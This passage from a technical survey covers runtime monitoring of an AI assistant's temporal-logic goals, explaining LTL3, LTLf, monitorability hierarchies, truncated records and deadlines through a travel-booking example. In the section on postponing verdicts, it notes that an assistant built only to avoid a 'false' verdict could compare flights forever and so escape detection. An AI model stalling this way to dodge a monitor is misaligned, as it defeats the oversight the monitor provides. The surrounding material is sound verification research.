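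The rule for a budget that runs out repeatedly also needs only one bit, which is set while the assistant is waiting for an approval. At each moment, the bit is set if *a* is false and either *n* is true or the bit was set at the previous moment. In the notation above, the bit is (¬*a*) S (*n* ∧ ¬*a*), and the rule forbids *b* whenever the bit is set. On the record in the first table, the bit is unset at moments 0 and 1 and set at moments 2 and 3, so the monitor reports the booking at moment 3, as progression did.

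The rule with the ten-moment delay becomes G(Y¹⁰ *n* → *a*), which means that if the money ran out ten moments ago, there must be an approval now. The monitor can store the last ten values of *n* in ten bits. These bits have 1,024 possible settings, as many as the automaton has waiting states, but the monitor never has to list them.

Every safety property that LTL can express can be written as G followed by a condition on the past, so in principle the method covers them all. But someone has to find the backward formula, and it may be much longer than the forward one.

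The method can also report a violation late, because it evaluates only what has happened, not what can still happen. For instance, G ¬Y *b* means that no moment comes immediately after a booking. A booking makes the prefix bad immediately, but this monitor reports the violation one moment later, when Y *b* becomes true. Writing the rule as G ¬*b* removes the delay.

### Progression and automata compared

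In September 2026, Winkler and colleagues published an experimental comparison of progression and automata. They used LTLf, so they considered only finite continuations of a prefix. Their monitors have two provisional verdicts, where LTL3 has only "inconclusive". The two permanent verdicts correspond to good and bad prefixes.

The progression monitor calls the satisfiability checker BLACK after each moment and stores the answers, because the same formulas tend to recur. The automaton monitor first builds the whole automaton with an existing program, either Lydia or Spot. A third, combined monitor starts with progression while a separate thread builds the automaton, and switches to the automaton if it is finished in time.

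Winkler and colleagues tested the monitors on two collections of formula-trace pairs. The first has 4,471 pairs, with formulas from a 2025 competition for programs that construct controllers automatically. These formulas average 5,000 symbols, and the traces have 500 moments. The second has 3,637 pairs from records of real business processes. Each formula joins many small rules that a program extracted from a record, and the traces average 18 moments. Every monitor had 180 seconds for each pair.

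On the business records, the monitors finished the following numbers of pairs. The times are medians over the pairs that each monitor finished.

| Monitor | Pairs finished, of 3,637 | Share | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automaton (Spot) | 2,621 | 72% | 0.01 s |
| Progression | 3,535 | 97% | 0.19 s |
| Combined | 3,577 | 98% | 0.11 s |

Over both collections, progression handled 18% more pairs than the automaton monitor, and the combined monitor handled about 30% more. When both single methods finished, the automaton monitor was about twice as fast. Construction took more than 90% of its time, and nearly all its timeouts occurred then. Winkler and colleagues found that automata had no advantage on competition formulas with more than about 1,000 symbols or 80 propositions.

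Progression timed out on some pairs that the automaton monitor could handle, and in every such case the correct final verdict was permanent. Winkler and colleagues suspect that this happens because BLACK finds a satisfying continuation more easily than it proves that none exists. A monitor needs that proof before it can report a violation, so progression is most likely to time out when there is a violation to report.

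The experiment favours progression in one respect, because it counts the full work of building an automaton for every trace. A company that runs the same assistant under the same rules every day could build the automaton once and reuse it for every run. Winkler and colleagues acknowledge this, and add that storing progression's results between runs would gradually build the same automaton.

Progression had a clearer lead on rules that involve numbers. For example, a goal might require a quantity *x* to increase at every step and to equal 2 at some point. If *x* is 0 and then 3, the goal is unattainable because *x* can't come back down to 2. Progression keeps the current number in the remaining formula, which now requires the next value to exceed 3 and some later value to equal 2. A satisfiability checker that can do arithmetic detects the conflict. An automaton that treats "*x* has increased"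 and "*x* equals 2" as unrelated propositions can't, so the automaton method needs an additional, possibly infinite, structure to track the numbers. Of 36 test problems, progression finished 32 and the automaton method 19, and progression was faster on every problem that both finished. No method can succeed on all such rules, because the monitoring problem for LTLf with arithmetic is undecidable.

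When an agent must follow many rules, progression can also report a separate verdict on each, which helps a user find the rule that the agent broke. A single large automaton gives only the verdict on the conjunction of the rules. The monitor still has to test that conjunction to detect conflicts between rules.

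## Goals that no finite record can settle

A user may want the assistant to answer every message it receives. If *r* means that a message arrives and *s* means that the assistant sends an answer, the goal is G(*r* → F *s*), which means that whenever *r* is true, *s* is true then or later. A monitor for this goal reports "inconclusive" after every prefix, whatever the assistant does.

Amjad and colleagues prove this by continuing an arbitrary prefix *u* in two ways:

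- After *u*, *s* is true at every moment. Any message still waiting at the end of *u* gets its answer at the next moment, and every later message gets one immediately. This trace satisfies the goal.
- After *u*, *r* is true at every moment and *s* is never true. The first message after *u* never gets an answer. This trace violates the goal.

The first continuation shows that *u* isn't bad, and the second shows that it isn't good. An assistant that has ignored its messages for a year therefore gets the same verdict as one that has answered each message immediately.

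No finite prefix can settle "infinitely often", G F *p*, because *p* could be true at every later moment or at none. The same two continuations show this for F G *p*.

Engineers write many goals that no finite record can settle. Of the 97 pattern formulas that Bauer and colleagues tested, 43 gave a monitor with only one state, which always returns "inconclusive".

### Ugly prefixes

Bauer and colleagues call a prefix ugly if no finite extension of it is good or bad. Every prefix of G(*r* → F *s*) is ugly, including the empty one. Other goals have ugly prefixes only on some runs. *A Formal Framework for Noisy Runtime Verification* (2026) gives the example *p* ∧ G F *p*. If *p* is false at the first moment, the prefix is bad. If *p* is true, only G F *p* remains, and the prefix is ugly.

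Some inconclusive prefixes are not ugly. While the assistant waits for approval without booking, the next moment could still make the prefix good or bad for the travel rule. *Four-valued monitorability of ω-regular languages* (2020) introduces names for such prefixes. A positive prefix can still become good but not bad, a negative prefix can still become bad but not good, and a neutral prefix, such as the one in the travel example, can become either.

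LTL3 returns "inconclusive" in all these cases, so a user can't tell from the verdict whether it is worth waiting for a conclusive one. Every extension of an ugly prefix is also ugly, so a monitor that detects one can stop. *On monitoring linear temporal properties* (Havelund and Peled, 2023) describes a monitor that checks after each event which verdicts are still possible and stops when none are.

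### Degrees of monitorability

Researchers disagree about how many ugly prefixes a property may have and still count as "monitorable". Amjad and colleagues arrange the main definitions in a hierarchy. From the most permissive to the strictest, they are:

- A property is weakly monitorable if it has at least one good or bad prefix.
- A property is monitorable, in Bauer and colleagues' sense, if it has no ugly prefixes.
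- An obligation property is a finite combination of safety and guarantee properties using "and", "or" and "not".
- A property is strongly monitorable if every trace has a good or bad prefix.

The first two definitions have both been credited to a 2006 paper by Pnueli and Zaks. By Bauer and colleagues' account, this is because Pnueli and Zaks asked whether a verdict is still possible after a given prefix. Asking this about the empty prefix gives weak monitorability, and asking it about every prefix gives the second definition.

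The formula (G F *a*) ∨ X *b* is weakly monitorable but not monitorable. If *b* is true at moment 1, the prefix is good. Otherwise only G F *a* remains, so the prefix is ugly and no further observations can produce a verdict. Joining two weakly monitorable goals with "and" can produce a goal that isn't weakly monitorable. For example, (G F *a*) ∨ X *b* and (G F *a*) ∨ X ¬*b* are both weakly monitorable, but their conjunction is equivalent to G F *a*, which isn't. In Bauer and colleagues' sample, none of the 54 formulas that could get a verdict had an ugly prefix, so every weakly monitorable formula was also monitorable.

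Obligation properties never have ugly prefixes. For a safety property, take any prefix *u*. If every continuation satisfies the property, *u* is good. If some continuation violates it, that trace has a bad prefix, which either extends *u* or is part of it. Exchanging "good" and "bad" gives the proof for guarantee properties, and negation only swaps the two kinds of prefix. For φ ∧ ψ, extend *u* until φ has a verdict. If the verdict is "false", the conjunction is false. If it is "true", extend further until ψ has a verdict, which is also the verdict on the conjunction.

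This argument works only for finitely many conjuncts. For any number *i*, the property "at least *i* approvals happen" has no ugly prefixes. But all these properties together require infinitely many approvals, and then every prefix is ugly.

To find a monitorable property that isn't an obligation property, Amjad and colleagues start with any non-obligation property and add every trace in which some new event *c* occurs. Starting with G F *a* gives (F *c*) ∨ (G F *a*). This formula has no ugly prefixes, because adding a moment with *c* makes any prefix good. Among traces without *c*, however, it reduces to G F *a*, for which every prefix is ugly. An obligation property would still have no ugly prefixes among these traces, so the formula isn't an obligation property.

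Suppose *a* means that the assistant checks the inbox and *c* means that the user cancels the service. The goal then counts as monitorable, but the only possible verdict is "true" when the user cancels, so the monitor can never report anything about the inbox. Havelund and Peled cite a similar case, G((*r* → F *s*) ∧ ¬(*r* ∧ X *r*)), which extends the goal about messages by banning messages at two consecutive moments. Any prefix can now be extended to a bad one, so the goal is monitorable, but a monitor still can't detect an unanswered message.

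Diekert, Muscholl and Walukiewicz (2015), in *A Note on Monitors and Büchi automata*, show that this trick works for any property. Once a symbol that must never occur is added, a monitor with three states can wait for it. They compare this to checking a text in 7-bit ASCII by waiting for one of its 33 non-printable characters. Such a monitor is small and correct, but it reveals almost nothing about the property. They ask whether there is a more robust definition of monitorability that is still useful.

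Some obligation properties are neither safety nor guarantee properties. Bauer and colleagues give the example ((*p* ∨ *q*) U *r*) ∨ G *p*. Let *p* mean that the assistant is idle, *q* that it is searching for hotels and *r* that the user confirms the trip. The assistant may only idle or search until the user confirms, and if the user never confirms, it must always be idle. The prefix becomes good once the user confirms, and bad if the assistant does anything else first. If neither happens, the monitor reports "inconclusive" forever. It does so both for an assistant that always idles, which satisfies the goal, and for one that always searches, which violates it. An endless series of inconclusive verdicts can therefore mean either satisfaction or violation here, unlike for a safety or guarantee property.

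Amjad and colleagues show that the strongly monitorable properties are exactly those that are both safety and guarantee properties. G ¬*b* is a safety property but isn't strongly monitorable, because no prefix of a trace without bookings is good or bad. X *b* is strongly monitorable, because the first two moments always determine whether it holds.

The names for these classes aren't standard. Havelund and Peled call a property weakly monitorable only if it has some ugly prefixes and some that aren't ugly, which excludes monitorable properties. *Time for Timed Monitorability* (2025), which studies properties with clock times, calls a property "strongly monitorable" if it has no ugly prefixes. Some definitions of "monitorable" admit only safety properties. *An Operational Guide to Monitorability* points out that these definitions exclude "failure never occurs and eventually success is reached",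 although a monitor can report every failure.

### Which verdicts a goal can get

Knowing that a goal is monitorable doesn't tell a user which verdicts to expect. Havelund and Peled's classification does. A property is always finitely refutable if every violating trace has a bad prefix, sometimes finitely refutable if some violating traces have one and others don't, and never finitely refutable if none has one. They classify satisfaction by good prefixes in the same way. Each of the nine combinations occurs:

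| | Always satisfiable | Sometimes satisfiable | Never satisfiable |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Always refutable** | X *p* | *p* ∨ G *q* | G *p* |
| **Sometimes refutable** | *p* ∧ F *q* | (*p* ∨ G F *p*) ∧ X *q* | F *p* ∧ G *q* |
| **Never refutable** | F *p* | G *p* ∨ F *q* | G F *p* |

The safety properties in the top row and the guarantee properties in the left column have no ugly prefixes. The bottom row contains the liveness properties, and for those in the bottom right cell, every prefix is ugly.

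The other three cells contain both monitorable and non-monitorable properties. F *p* ∧ G *q* has no ugly prefixes, because *q* can always fail. But (G F *p*) ∧ X *q*, in the same cell, has only ugly prefixes once *q* has been true at moment 1. In the cell with G *p* ∨ F *q*, Havelund and Peled give (¬*p* U F(*p* ∧ X ¬*p*)) ∨ G F *p* as a non-monitorable property, but it is equivalent to F *p*, which is monitorable. Amjad and colleagues' formula (G F *a*) ∨ X *b* is a correct example for that cell.

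### Where agents' goals belong

The table below classifies the goal types of Dastani and colleagues, together with the weak until and the "respond" goal from the start of this section. It assumes that the propositions are independent.

| Goal type | Formula | Refutable | Satisfiable | Class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Achieve | F φ | never | always | guarantee |
| Maintain | G φ | always | never | safety |
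| Maintain until (strong) | φ U τ | sometimes | always | guarantee |
| Maintain until (weak) | φ W τ | always | sometimes | safety |
| Achieve, then maintain | F(τ ∧ (φ U τ′)) | never | always | guarantee |
| Triggered maintenance | G(τ → (φ U τ′)) | sometimes | never | monitorable, but not an obligation |
| Achieve, then maintain forever | F(τ ∧ G φ) | never | never | not weakly monitorable |
| Respond | G(τ → F φ) | never | never | not weakly monitorable |

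The strong and weak forms of "before" belong to the same classes as the strong and weak forms of "until".

Triggered maintenance includes the rule for a budget that can run out repeatedly, G(*exhausted* → ((¬*b*) U *a*)). Any prefix can be extended to a bad one by an unapproved booking after the budget runs out, so no prefix is ugly. But on traces without bookings, the rule reduces to G(*exhausted* → F *a*), a "respond" goal. A monitor can therefore catch every unapproved booking but can't detect that an approval never comes. Replacing U with W removes the requirement that approval eventually comes, which makes the rule a safety property.

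Suppose a user gives the assistant an "achieve, then maintain forever" goal, such as to reserve a room and keep it reserved from then on, written F G *reserved*. The assistant can replace a lost reservation, and the trace satisfies the goal if one reservation eventually lasts forever, so no number of lost reservations makes a prefix bad. A user who wants the first reservation to last can instead write F *reserved* ∧ G(*reserved* → G *reserved*). This is an obligation property, and the first lost reservation violates it.

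A "respond" goal needs a deadline before a monitor can report an unanswered message.

### The cost of deciding monitorability

For a goal that isn't in the table, a program can build the monitor and look for a reachable "inconclusive" state from which no path leads to "true" or "false". If there is no such state, the goal is monitorable. Havelund and Peled consider the monitor's possible doubly exponential size acceptable for this check, because it happens before the run and formulas are often short.

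Nobody has established how much memory is needed in the worst case to decide whether an LTL formula is monitorable. When the goal is given as a Büchi automaton, the problem is PSPACE-complete. Translating an LTL formula into an automaton can increase its size exponentially, so Diekert and colleagues obtain only an exponential upper bound on memory, which places the problem for formulas in EXPSPACE. The best lower bound they could prove is PSPACE-hardness. For comparison, deciding whether a formula defines a safety property is PSPACE-complete, and deciding whether it defines a liveness property is EXPSPACE-complete.

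Two papers give exact answers, but they contradict each other. *Monitorability of ω-regular languages* (2010) presents a proof that the problem for LTL is PSPACE-complete, though Diekert and colleagues still treated the question as open five years later. Havelund and Peled state that it is EXPSPACE-complete, but their proof of the lower bound has a gap. It assumes that a good prefix for F φ always ends with a good prefix for φ. This is false if φ is

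(*a* ∧ G F *p*) ∨ (¬*a* ∧ F G ¬*p*).

On traces where *p* is true infinitely often, φ is true at every moment with *a*. On all other traces, φ is true at every moment without *a*. A prefix that contains one moment of each kind is therefore good for F φ. But φ has no good prefixes, because no prefix determines whether *p* will be true infinitely often. The lower bound may still be correct, but this argument doesn't prove it. The lecture notes *Runtime Verification* (2026) still give only PSPACE-hardness and the EXPSPACE upper bound.

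### Postponing the verdict forever

Even a goal without ugly prefixes may never get a verdict. Suppose a user tells the assistant to keep comparing flights until it books one. This goal is *p* U *q*, where *p* means that the assistant is comparing flights and *q* means that it books one. If the assistant compares flights forever and never books, every prefix is inconclusive. No prefix is ugly, because the assistant could still satisfy the goal by booking at the next moment, or violate it by stopping the comparison without booking. The whole trace violates the goal, but no monitor ever reports a violation.

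"Monitorable" means only that a verdict remains possible after every prefix. Amjad and colleagues call a trace unmonitorable if it has no good or bad prefix, and a monitorable property can have such traces. In the travel example, the finance office could delay the verdict by withholding approval. Here the assistant controls both events, so it can delay the verdict on its own. If it is designed only to avoid the verdict "false", it can do so by comparing flights forever as well as by booking one.

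If events were random, a monitor would be very unlikely to run forever without reaching a verdict. Diekert and colleagues prove that every monitorable LTL property has a fixed finite sequence of events that produces a verdict when added to the end of any prefix. For *p* U *q*, a single moment with a booking is enough. If every combination of events had at least some fixed chance of occurring at each moment, whatever had happened before, the sequence would eventually occur with probability 1. But an agent that chooses its actions can avoid the sequence forever.

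Abate and colleagues avoid this problem by considering only safety properties. They argue that ensuring a liveness condition, such as reaching a goal region, would essentially mean designing a correct controller, which their method is meant to avoid.

Every strongly monitorable goal gets a verdict within a number of moments fixed by the goal. Suppose instead that a goal had inconclusive prefixes of every length. A finite set of propositions allows only finitely many combinations at each moment, so at least one first moment must begin arbitrarily long inconclusive prefixes. The same is true of at least one second moment after it, and so on. These choices form a trace on which every prefix is inconclusive, so the goal isn't strongly monitorable. A user who wants to be certain of a verdict on the booking therefore has to set a limit on how long the assistant may take.

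## Verdicts for runs that stop or are cut short

Suppose the assistant's log stops after two moments, with no approval and no booking. If the user has closed the task, the run is over and no later approval can count, so (¬*b*) U *a* has failed. If the logging program crashed while the assistant kept working, the approval could still come. The log is identical in both cases, so a monitor also needs the reason the log stopped as input.

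### When the run is over

LTLf has the same formulas as LTL but reads them over finite, completed traces. De Giacomo and Vardi (2013), in *Linear Temporal Logic and Linear Dynamic Logic on Finite Traces*, define it by changing two clauses. On a trace whose last moment is *n*:

- X φ is true at moment *i* if *i* < *n* and φ is true at *i* + 1.
- φ U ψ is true at *i* if ψ is true at some *k* with *i* ≤ *k* ≤ *n*, and φ is true at every *j* with *i* ≤ *j* < *k*.

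F and G likewise cover only the moments up to *n*. X φ is false at the last moment for every φ, because there is no next moment, so X is called a strong next. The weak next, written N φ here, is defined as ¬X ¬φ and is true at the last moment for every φ. On infinite traces, X and N are equivalent. *A note on the reduction from LTLf to LTL* (2026) gives the general rule that whatever a strong operator requires must happen before the trace ends.

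If the run ended where the log ends, (¬*b*) U *a* is false because *a* is never true. The weak form, (¬*b*) W *a*, is true because *b* is never true. LTL3 gives the two rules the same verdict on every prefix, but their verdicts can differ, as they do here, once the run is known to have ended.

Other formulas change their meaning on finite runs. De Giacomo and Vardi point out that G F *p* and F G *p* both reduce to "*p* is true at the last moment". If the finance office approves and revokes a budget in alternate months, the verdict on either formula depends only on the month the run stops. The goal of answering every message, G(*r* → F *s*), still makes sense. It now requires an answer to each message by the end of the run, and a completed run always shows whether it was met.

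LTL can express the same conditions if the trace records whether the run is still going. De Giacomo and Vardi add a proposition, *Tail*, that is true until the run ends and false forever after. F *s* then becomes F(*Tail* ∧ *s*), so an answer after the end doesn't count. They use this translation to show that LTLf satisfiability, like that of LTL, is PSPACE-complete. A monitor also needs something in the log to mark the end of the task, because otherwise it can't determine when to give the final LTLf verdict.

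### Four states while the run continues

De Giacomo, De Masellis and colleagues (2014), in *LTLf and LDLf Monitoring*, monitor business processes, where every case closes eventually. Until then, each rule is in one of four states:

- Permanently satisfied: the trace so far satisfies the rule, and so does every finite extension.
- Temporarily satisfied: the trace so far satisfies the rule, but some extension violates it.
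- Temporarily violated: the trace so far violates the rule, but some extension satisfies it.
- Permanently violated: the trace so far violates the rule, and so does every extension.

When the run ends, a temporary state becomes final.

Winkler and colleagues compute the state by progressing the formula twice at each moment, once as if the run ended there and once as if it continued. Suppose the formula is (¬*b*) U *a* and neither *a* nor *b* is true. If the run ends, the formula becomes *false*, so the rule is violated. If the run continues, the formula is unchanged and some trace satisfies it, so the violation is temporary.

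The table shows which states each rule can reach. The first five rows are patterns from DECLARE, a language for business rules that De Giacomo and colleagues use, and the last row is the strong travel rule.

| Rule | Formula | Temporarily satisfied | Temporarily violated | Permanently satisfied | Permanently violated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existence | F *a* | no | yes | yes | no |
| At most once | G(*b* → N G ¬*b*) | yes | no | no | yes |
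| Response | G(*r* → F *s*) | yes | yes | no | no |
| Precedence | (¬*b*) W *a* | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Succession | ((¬*s*) W *r*) ∧ G(*r* → F *s*) | yes | yes | no | yes |
| Strong until | (¬*b*) U *a* | no | yes | yes | yes |

Winkler and colleagues remark that every LTLf formula is monitorable, whereas some LTL formulas are not. This is true in the sense that the monitor can always report a state, which becomes final when the run ends. But the response rule never reaches a permanent state while the run continues. The rule is temporarily violated whenever a message is waiting and temporarily satisfied otherwise.

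The state of one rule can also activate another. De Giacomo and colleagues give the example of compensation, where a rule applies only once another has been permanently violated. A user could require the assistant to cancel any trip it booked in breach of the travel rule. De Giacomo and colleagues write such conditions in LDLf, which extends LTLf with regular expressions.

### Safety and liveness on finite traces

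*Safety and Liveness on Finite Words* (Geatti, Pessotto and Tonetta, 2025) defines safety and liveness for completed runs by replacing infinite continuations with finite ones. A property is a safety property if every finite trace that violates it has a prefix with no finite extension that satisfies it. It is a liveness property if every finite trace has a finite extension that satisfies it. *A Cut-Free Sequent Calculus for the Analysis of Finite-Trace Properties* (2025) credits the safety definition to earlier work by Grigore Roşu and the liveness definition to earlier work by Pasqua and Mastroeni.

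Geatti and colleagues prove that the safety properties are exactly the prefix-closed ones, meaning that every prefix of a satisfying trace also satisfies the property. A safety rule can therefore never be temporarily violated, and a liveness rule can never be permanently violated. In the table, "at most once" and precedence are safety rules, existence and response are liveness rules, and succession and the strong until are neither.

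The decomposition theorem also holds for finite traces. Any property that a finite automaton can recognise is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. For (¬*b*) U *a*, the safety part is again (¬*b*) W *a*.

A formula can change class between infinite and finite traces. Suppose every booking must be followed by a receipt at the next moment, G(*b* → X *receipt*). This is a safety property on infinite traces, since nothing can undo a missing receipt. It isn't one on finite traces, because a run that stops right after a booking violates the rule, but adding one more moment with a receipt repairs it. Replacing X with N makes the formula a safety property again.

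Geatti and colleagues also show that some goals become too strict when an engineer treats every partial run of a system as a completed one. The system then satisfies F *p* only if *p* is true at the first moment, because one of the "completed" runs stops there. G F *p* requires *p* at the last moment of every partial run, so it becomes equivalent to G *p*. Both goals are reasonable for a system that keeps running, but few systems meet these stricter versions.

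### When only the record ends

Hardware engineers have this problem whenever they stop a chip simulation that would have kept running. In *Reasoning with Temporal Logic on Truncated Paths*, Eisner, Fisman and colleagues (2003) call the record of such a run truncated and define three ways to evaluate a formula on it. When the record leaves the formula's value in doubt, the weak view counts the formula as true and the strong view counts it as false. The neutral view gives the formula its LTLf value, as if the run were complete.

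The definition extends the clauses past the end of the record, where every formula holds in the weak view and none holds in the strong view. Negation switches between the two views, so ¬φ holds weakly exactly when φ does not hold strongly. On the assistant's log, (¬*b*) U *a* holds weakly, because an approval counts as arriving just after the record stops. Neither (¬*b*) U *a* nor (¬*b*) W *a* holds strongly. On a truncated record, then, both operators act like W in the weak view and like U in the strong view.

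Eisner and colleagues state that whatever holds strongly also holds neutrally, and whatever holds neutrally also holds weakly. A formula that holds strongly continues to hold on every extension of the record, and one that does not hold weakly continues to fail. However, a formula and its negation can both hold weakly. For example, X X *p* and ¬X X *p* both hold weakly on a record of one moment.

The right view depends on how the test ends. Eisner and Fisman consider a design in which every request must receive a grant. If the test runs until someone can confirm the correct output, a missing grant is a real failure, and the neutral view reports it. If the test may stop at any time, the neutral view can report a false failure, so the weak view is better. An engineer could get the same effect by rewriting U as W, but the formula should describe the design, which is the same in both tests. The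 strong view is seldom useful on its own because no formula of the form G φ holds strongly on a finite record.

If a formula fails in the weak view, the prefix is bad, but some bad prefixes do not make the formula fail weakly. A formula fails weakly exactly on the prefixes that Kupferman and Vardi call informative. For example, if the finance office closes its books before any approval, F *a* conflicts with the rule against later approvals, but the weak view does not reveal the conflict. Both formulas hold weakly, so their conjunction does too.

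Redefining the weak view so that a formula holds if some continuation satisfies it would detect the conflict. Eisner and Fisman explain why designers avoided that definition for hardware resets, which cancel all outstanding obligations. With a reset operator defined this way, checking a design takes non-elementary time, meaning no fixed-height stack of exponentials bounds it. With the weak view as it stands, the problem stays PSPACE-complete. A user who cancels the assistant's task in effect sends a reset. The missing approval no longer matters, but an unapproved booking made before the cancellation still counts as a violation.

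A record can also have gaps in the middle, for instance if the logging program crashed and restarted. Fisman and Kugler (2018) extend this approach to such records in *Temporal reasoning on incomplete paths*.

### Provisional verdicts

RV-LTL, another logic by Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart, keeps the definite verdicts of LTL3 and splits "inconclusive" into "possibly true" and "possibly false". *LTL Goal Specifications Revisited* (Bauer and Haslum, 2010) describes it as combining LTL3 with a finite-trace logic, so that when LTL3 is inconclusive, the monitor reports the value the formula would have if the trace ended now.

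This helps with goals that no finite record can settle. For G(*r* → F *s*), an assistant that has ignored its messages for a year gets "possibly false", and one that has answered them all gets "possibly true". But the verdict doesn't measure how badly the assistant is doing, since an unanswered message that arrived a second ago also produces "possibly false". For (¬*b*) U *a*, the monitor reports "possibly false" while the assistant waits, even though the rule allows it only to wait.

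The four RV-LTL verdicts resemble the four states for LTLf, but the definite RV-LTL verdicts depend on infinite continuations. For example, the goal G F *p* ∧ G F ¬*p* requires *p* to keep changing forever. On a finite trace, *p* would have to be both true and false at the last moment, so in LTLf the goal is permanently violated from the start. Infinite traces can satisfy the goal, so the RV-LTL verdict is never a definite violation. It is "possibly false" after every prefix, even on a run that satisfies the goal.

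### Repeating the last state

Bacchus and Kabanza treated a plan's last state as repeating forever, and this became the usual approach in planning. Bauer and Haslum consider it reasonable because classical planning assumes that only the plan's own actions change the world, so nothing can change after the last action.

They prove several results about this reading:

- Any two formulas that are equivalent in LTL remain equivalent, so a planner can rewrite goals in the usual ways.
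- Some formulas become equivalent that were not equivalent before. F G(*p* ∨ *q*) normally allows *p* and *q* to take turns forever, but in a state that never changes, one of them must stay true. The formula then means the same as (F G *p*) ∨ (F G *q*).
- For formulas without "next", the result agrees with LTLf. It is also true exactly when the RV-LTL verdict is "true" or "possibly true".
- Deciding whether any finite trace satisfies a formula under this reading is PSPACE-complete. The proof adds the condition that from some moment on no proposition changes, then uses ordinary LTL.

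A goal such as G F *p* ∧ G F ¬*p* is unsatisfiable here too, because *p* must eventually stop changing. Bauer and Haslum show that such a goal can be expressed even in PDDL3, a standard planning language that permits only a few kinds of constraint. Checking satisfiability first would keep a planner from searching for a plan that can't exist.

Repeating the last moment suits propositions that describe lasting facts, such as "the meeting is in the calendars", but it can give the wrong verdict when propositions describe events. For example, the rule G(*b* → X((¬*b*) W (*a* ∧ ¬*b*))) requires a new approval between each booking and the next. If a plan ends with a booking, repeating that moment makes the assistant book again at every later moment without approval, so a plan with a single trip violates the rule. Adding a final moment in which nothing happens avoids this.

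The assumption that nothing else happens is also wrong for an assistant that will stay switched on. Bauer and Haslum mention a stricter alternative, which accepts a plan only if LTL3 returns "true", meaning that the plan guarantees the goal whatever happens after it ends. An empty plan satisfies (¬*b*) W *a* if the last state repeats, but it fails the stricter test because an unapproved booking could follow.

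### One log under every reading

The next table applies all these readings to one log. Nothing is true at moment 0, and only *m* (the meeting is in the calendars) is true at moment 1. The last goal, X X *m*, where X is the strong next, requires *m* to be true at moment 2.

| Reading | Question it answers | (¬*b*) U *a* | (¬*b*) W *a* | F *m* | X X *m* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LTL3 | Do all infinite continuations agree? | inconclusive | inconclusive | true | inconclusive |
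| LTLf, or neutral view | Does the run satisfy the goal if it ends here? | false | true | true | false |
| LTLf with four states | Could a longer, finite run change that answer? | temporarily violated | temporarily satisfied | permanently satisfied | temporarily violated |
| Weak view | Is the record free of evidence against the goal? | true | true | true | true |
| Strong view | Does the record contain all the evidence needed for the goal? | false | false | true | false |
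| RV-LTL | Is the verdict settled for all infinite continuations, and if not, what would it be if the run ended here? | possibly false | possibly true | true | possibly false |
| Last state repeated | Is the goal satisfied if nothing changes from now on? | false | true | true | true |

F *m* gets a positive verdict under every reading because the log is a good prefix for it. The other goals are still open, and the readings differ in what they assume about the missing part. If a report lists the travel rule only as "false", a reader can't tell whether the assistant booked without approval or was still waiting when the task closed.

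### Adding a deadline

If a goal limits the waiting time, a finite record can show a violation, whatever comes after it. PDDL3 sets such a limit with the constraint "within *n*", which Bauer and Haslum translate as *a* ∨ X *a* ∨ … ∨ Xⁿ *a*. Any prefix with *n* + 1 moments and no approval is bad for this goal.

The same change works for answering messages, where the goal becomes G(*r* → (*s* ∨ X *s* ∨ … ∨ Xⁿ *s*)). A violation shows *n* moments after the first message that gets no answer in time. One answer covers all waiting messages in this formula, so the monitor only has to count how long the oldest one has waited. It needs only *n* + 2 states, including the one for "false".

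But the new goal is not equivalent to G(*r* → F *s*), because an answer at moment *n* + 1 satisfies the original goal and violates the new one. A short deadline produces alarms about assistants that are merely slow, and a long one delays alarms about assistants that have stopped answering. *Finitary languages* (2011) identifies two advantages of goals without a deadline: they don't depend on how finely time is divided into steps, and they replace more complicated safety conditions. If the user changes the log from one entry per hour to one per minute, F *s* needs no revision, but "within 24 steps" now means 24 minutes.

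*Finitary languages* also discusses a compromise, finitary liveness, which requires a fixed limit on the waiting time but leaves its value unspecified. This excludes an assistant that answers every message but takes one day over the first, two over the second, three over the third and so on. However, any delay seen so far is compatible with a larger limit, so no prefix is bad and a monitor can't detect the violation. It can do so only if the user chooses the limit's value.

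A run can also end before a deadline passes. Suppose the assistant has three moments to answer a message, and the task closes one moment after the message arrives, with no answer sent. In LTLf, the formula with X is false, because the remaining moments for an answer don't exist. With N it is true, so the assistant is excused. Extending the run by repeating its last state makes the formula false, because that state contains no answer. The phrase "within three moments" doesn't settle which outcome is fair, so whoever writes the deadline has to decide.

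It also matters whose action the deadline applies to. If the goal is "the budget is approved within five days", it is violated whenever the finance office takes longer. If the assistant can ask for approval, a user can instead require it to send the request within a day and keep (¬*b*) W *a* as the rule for booking. Both conditions have bad prefixes, and the assistant can satisfy both without help from the finance office.

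## Which continuations count as possible

Suppose the only person who can approve budgets leaves the company for good while the assistant is still waiting. A monitor for (¬*b*) U *a* goes on reporting "inconclusive". The usual test counts every sequence of moments as a possible continuation, including one in which somebody who no longer works there approves the budget. A stricter test counts only the continuations that the finance office can produce. One can also ask whether the assistant has any way to make sure that the goal is achieved. This gives three conditions:

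- The prefix is bad: no continuation at all satisfies the goal.
- The prefix is bad relative to a model: the model allows the prefix, but no continuation it allows satisfies the goal.
- The goal is unrealizable: the agent has no strategy that achieves it however the environment behaves within the model.

As long as the run stays within the model, each condition implies the one below it. If no continuation satisfies the goal, then no allowed continuation satisfies it. If no allowed continuation satisfies it, every strategy fails, because every strategy leads to at least one allowed continuation. The implications don't hold in reverse, so the conditions can become true at different times, from the last to the first.

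To see this, suppose a single approver works under these rules:

- While in post, the approver grants every request by the next moment.
- After giving notice, the approver may grant a request or ignore it.
- After the approver has left, nobody can approve anything.

At each moment the assistant sees the current situation and acts, and the result appears at the next moment. The assistant fails to send a request at moment 0. The table gives the verdicts on (¬*b*) U *a*.

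| Moment | Event | Unrealizable | Bad relative to the rules | Bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The approver is in post | no | no | no |
| 1 | The approver gives notice | yes | no | no |
| 2 | The approver leaves for good | yes | yes | no |
| 3 | The assistant books travel | yes | yes | yes |

At moment 0, the assistant can guarantee approval by requesting it. At moment 1, the approver might grant a request, but the assistant can't guarantee it. From moment 2 on, approval is impossible under the rules. The prefix becomes bad only when the assistant books, which it may never do.

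For the weak rule, (¬*b*) W *a*, all three conditions become true at moment 3, because until then the assistant can satisfy the rule by not booking. So the strong and weak rules can get different verdicts once a model limits the continuations.

### Monitoring with a model

In *Sliding between model checking and runtime verification*, Leucker asks why a monitor should consider continuations that the monitored program could never produce. However, a monitor that used the exact program as its model would have to determine, on the empty prefix, whether every run of the program satisfies the goal. This is the model-checking problem, which can require too much computation for large programs, and avoiding it is one reason to monitor single runs.

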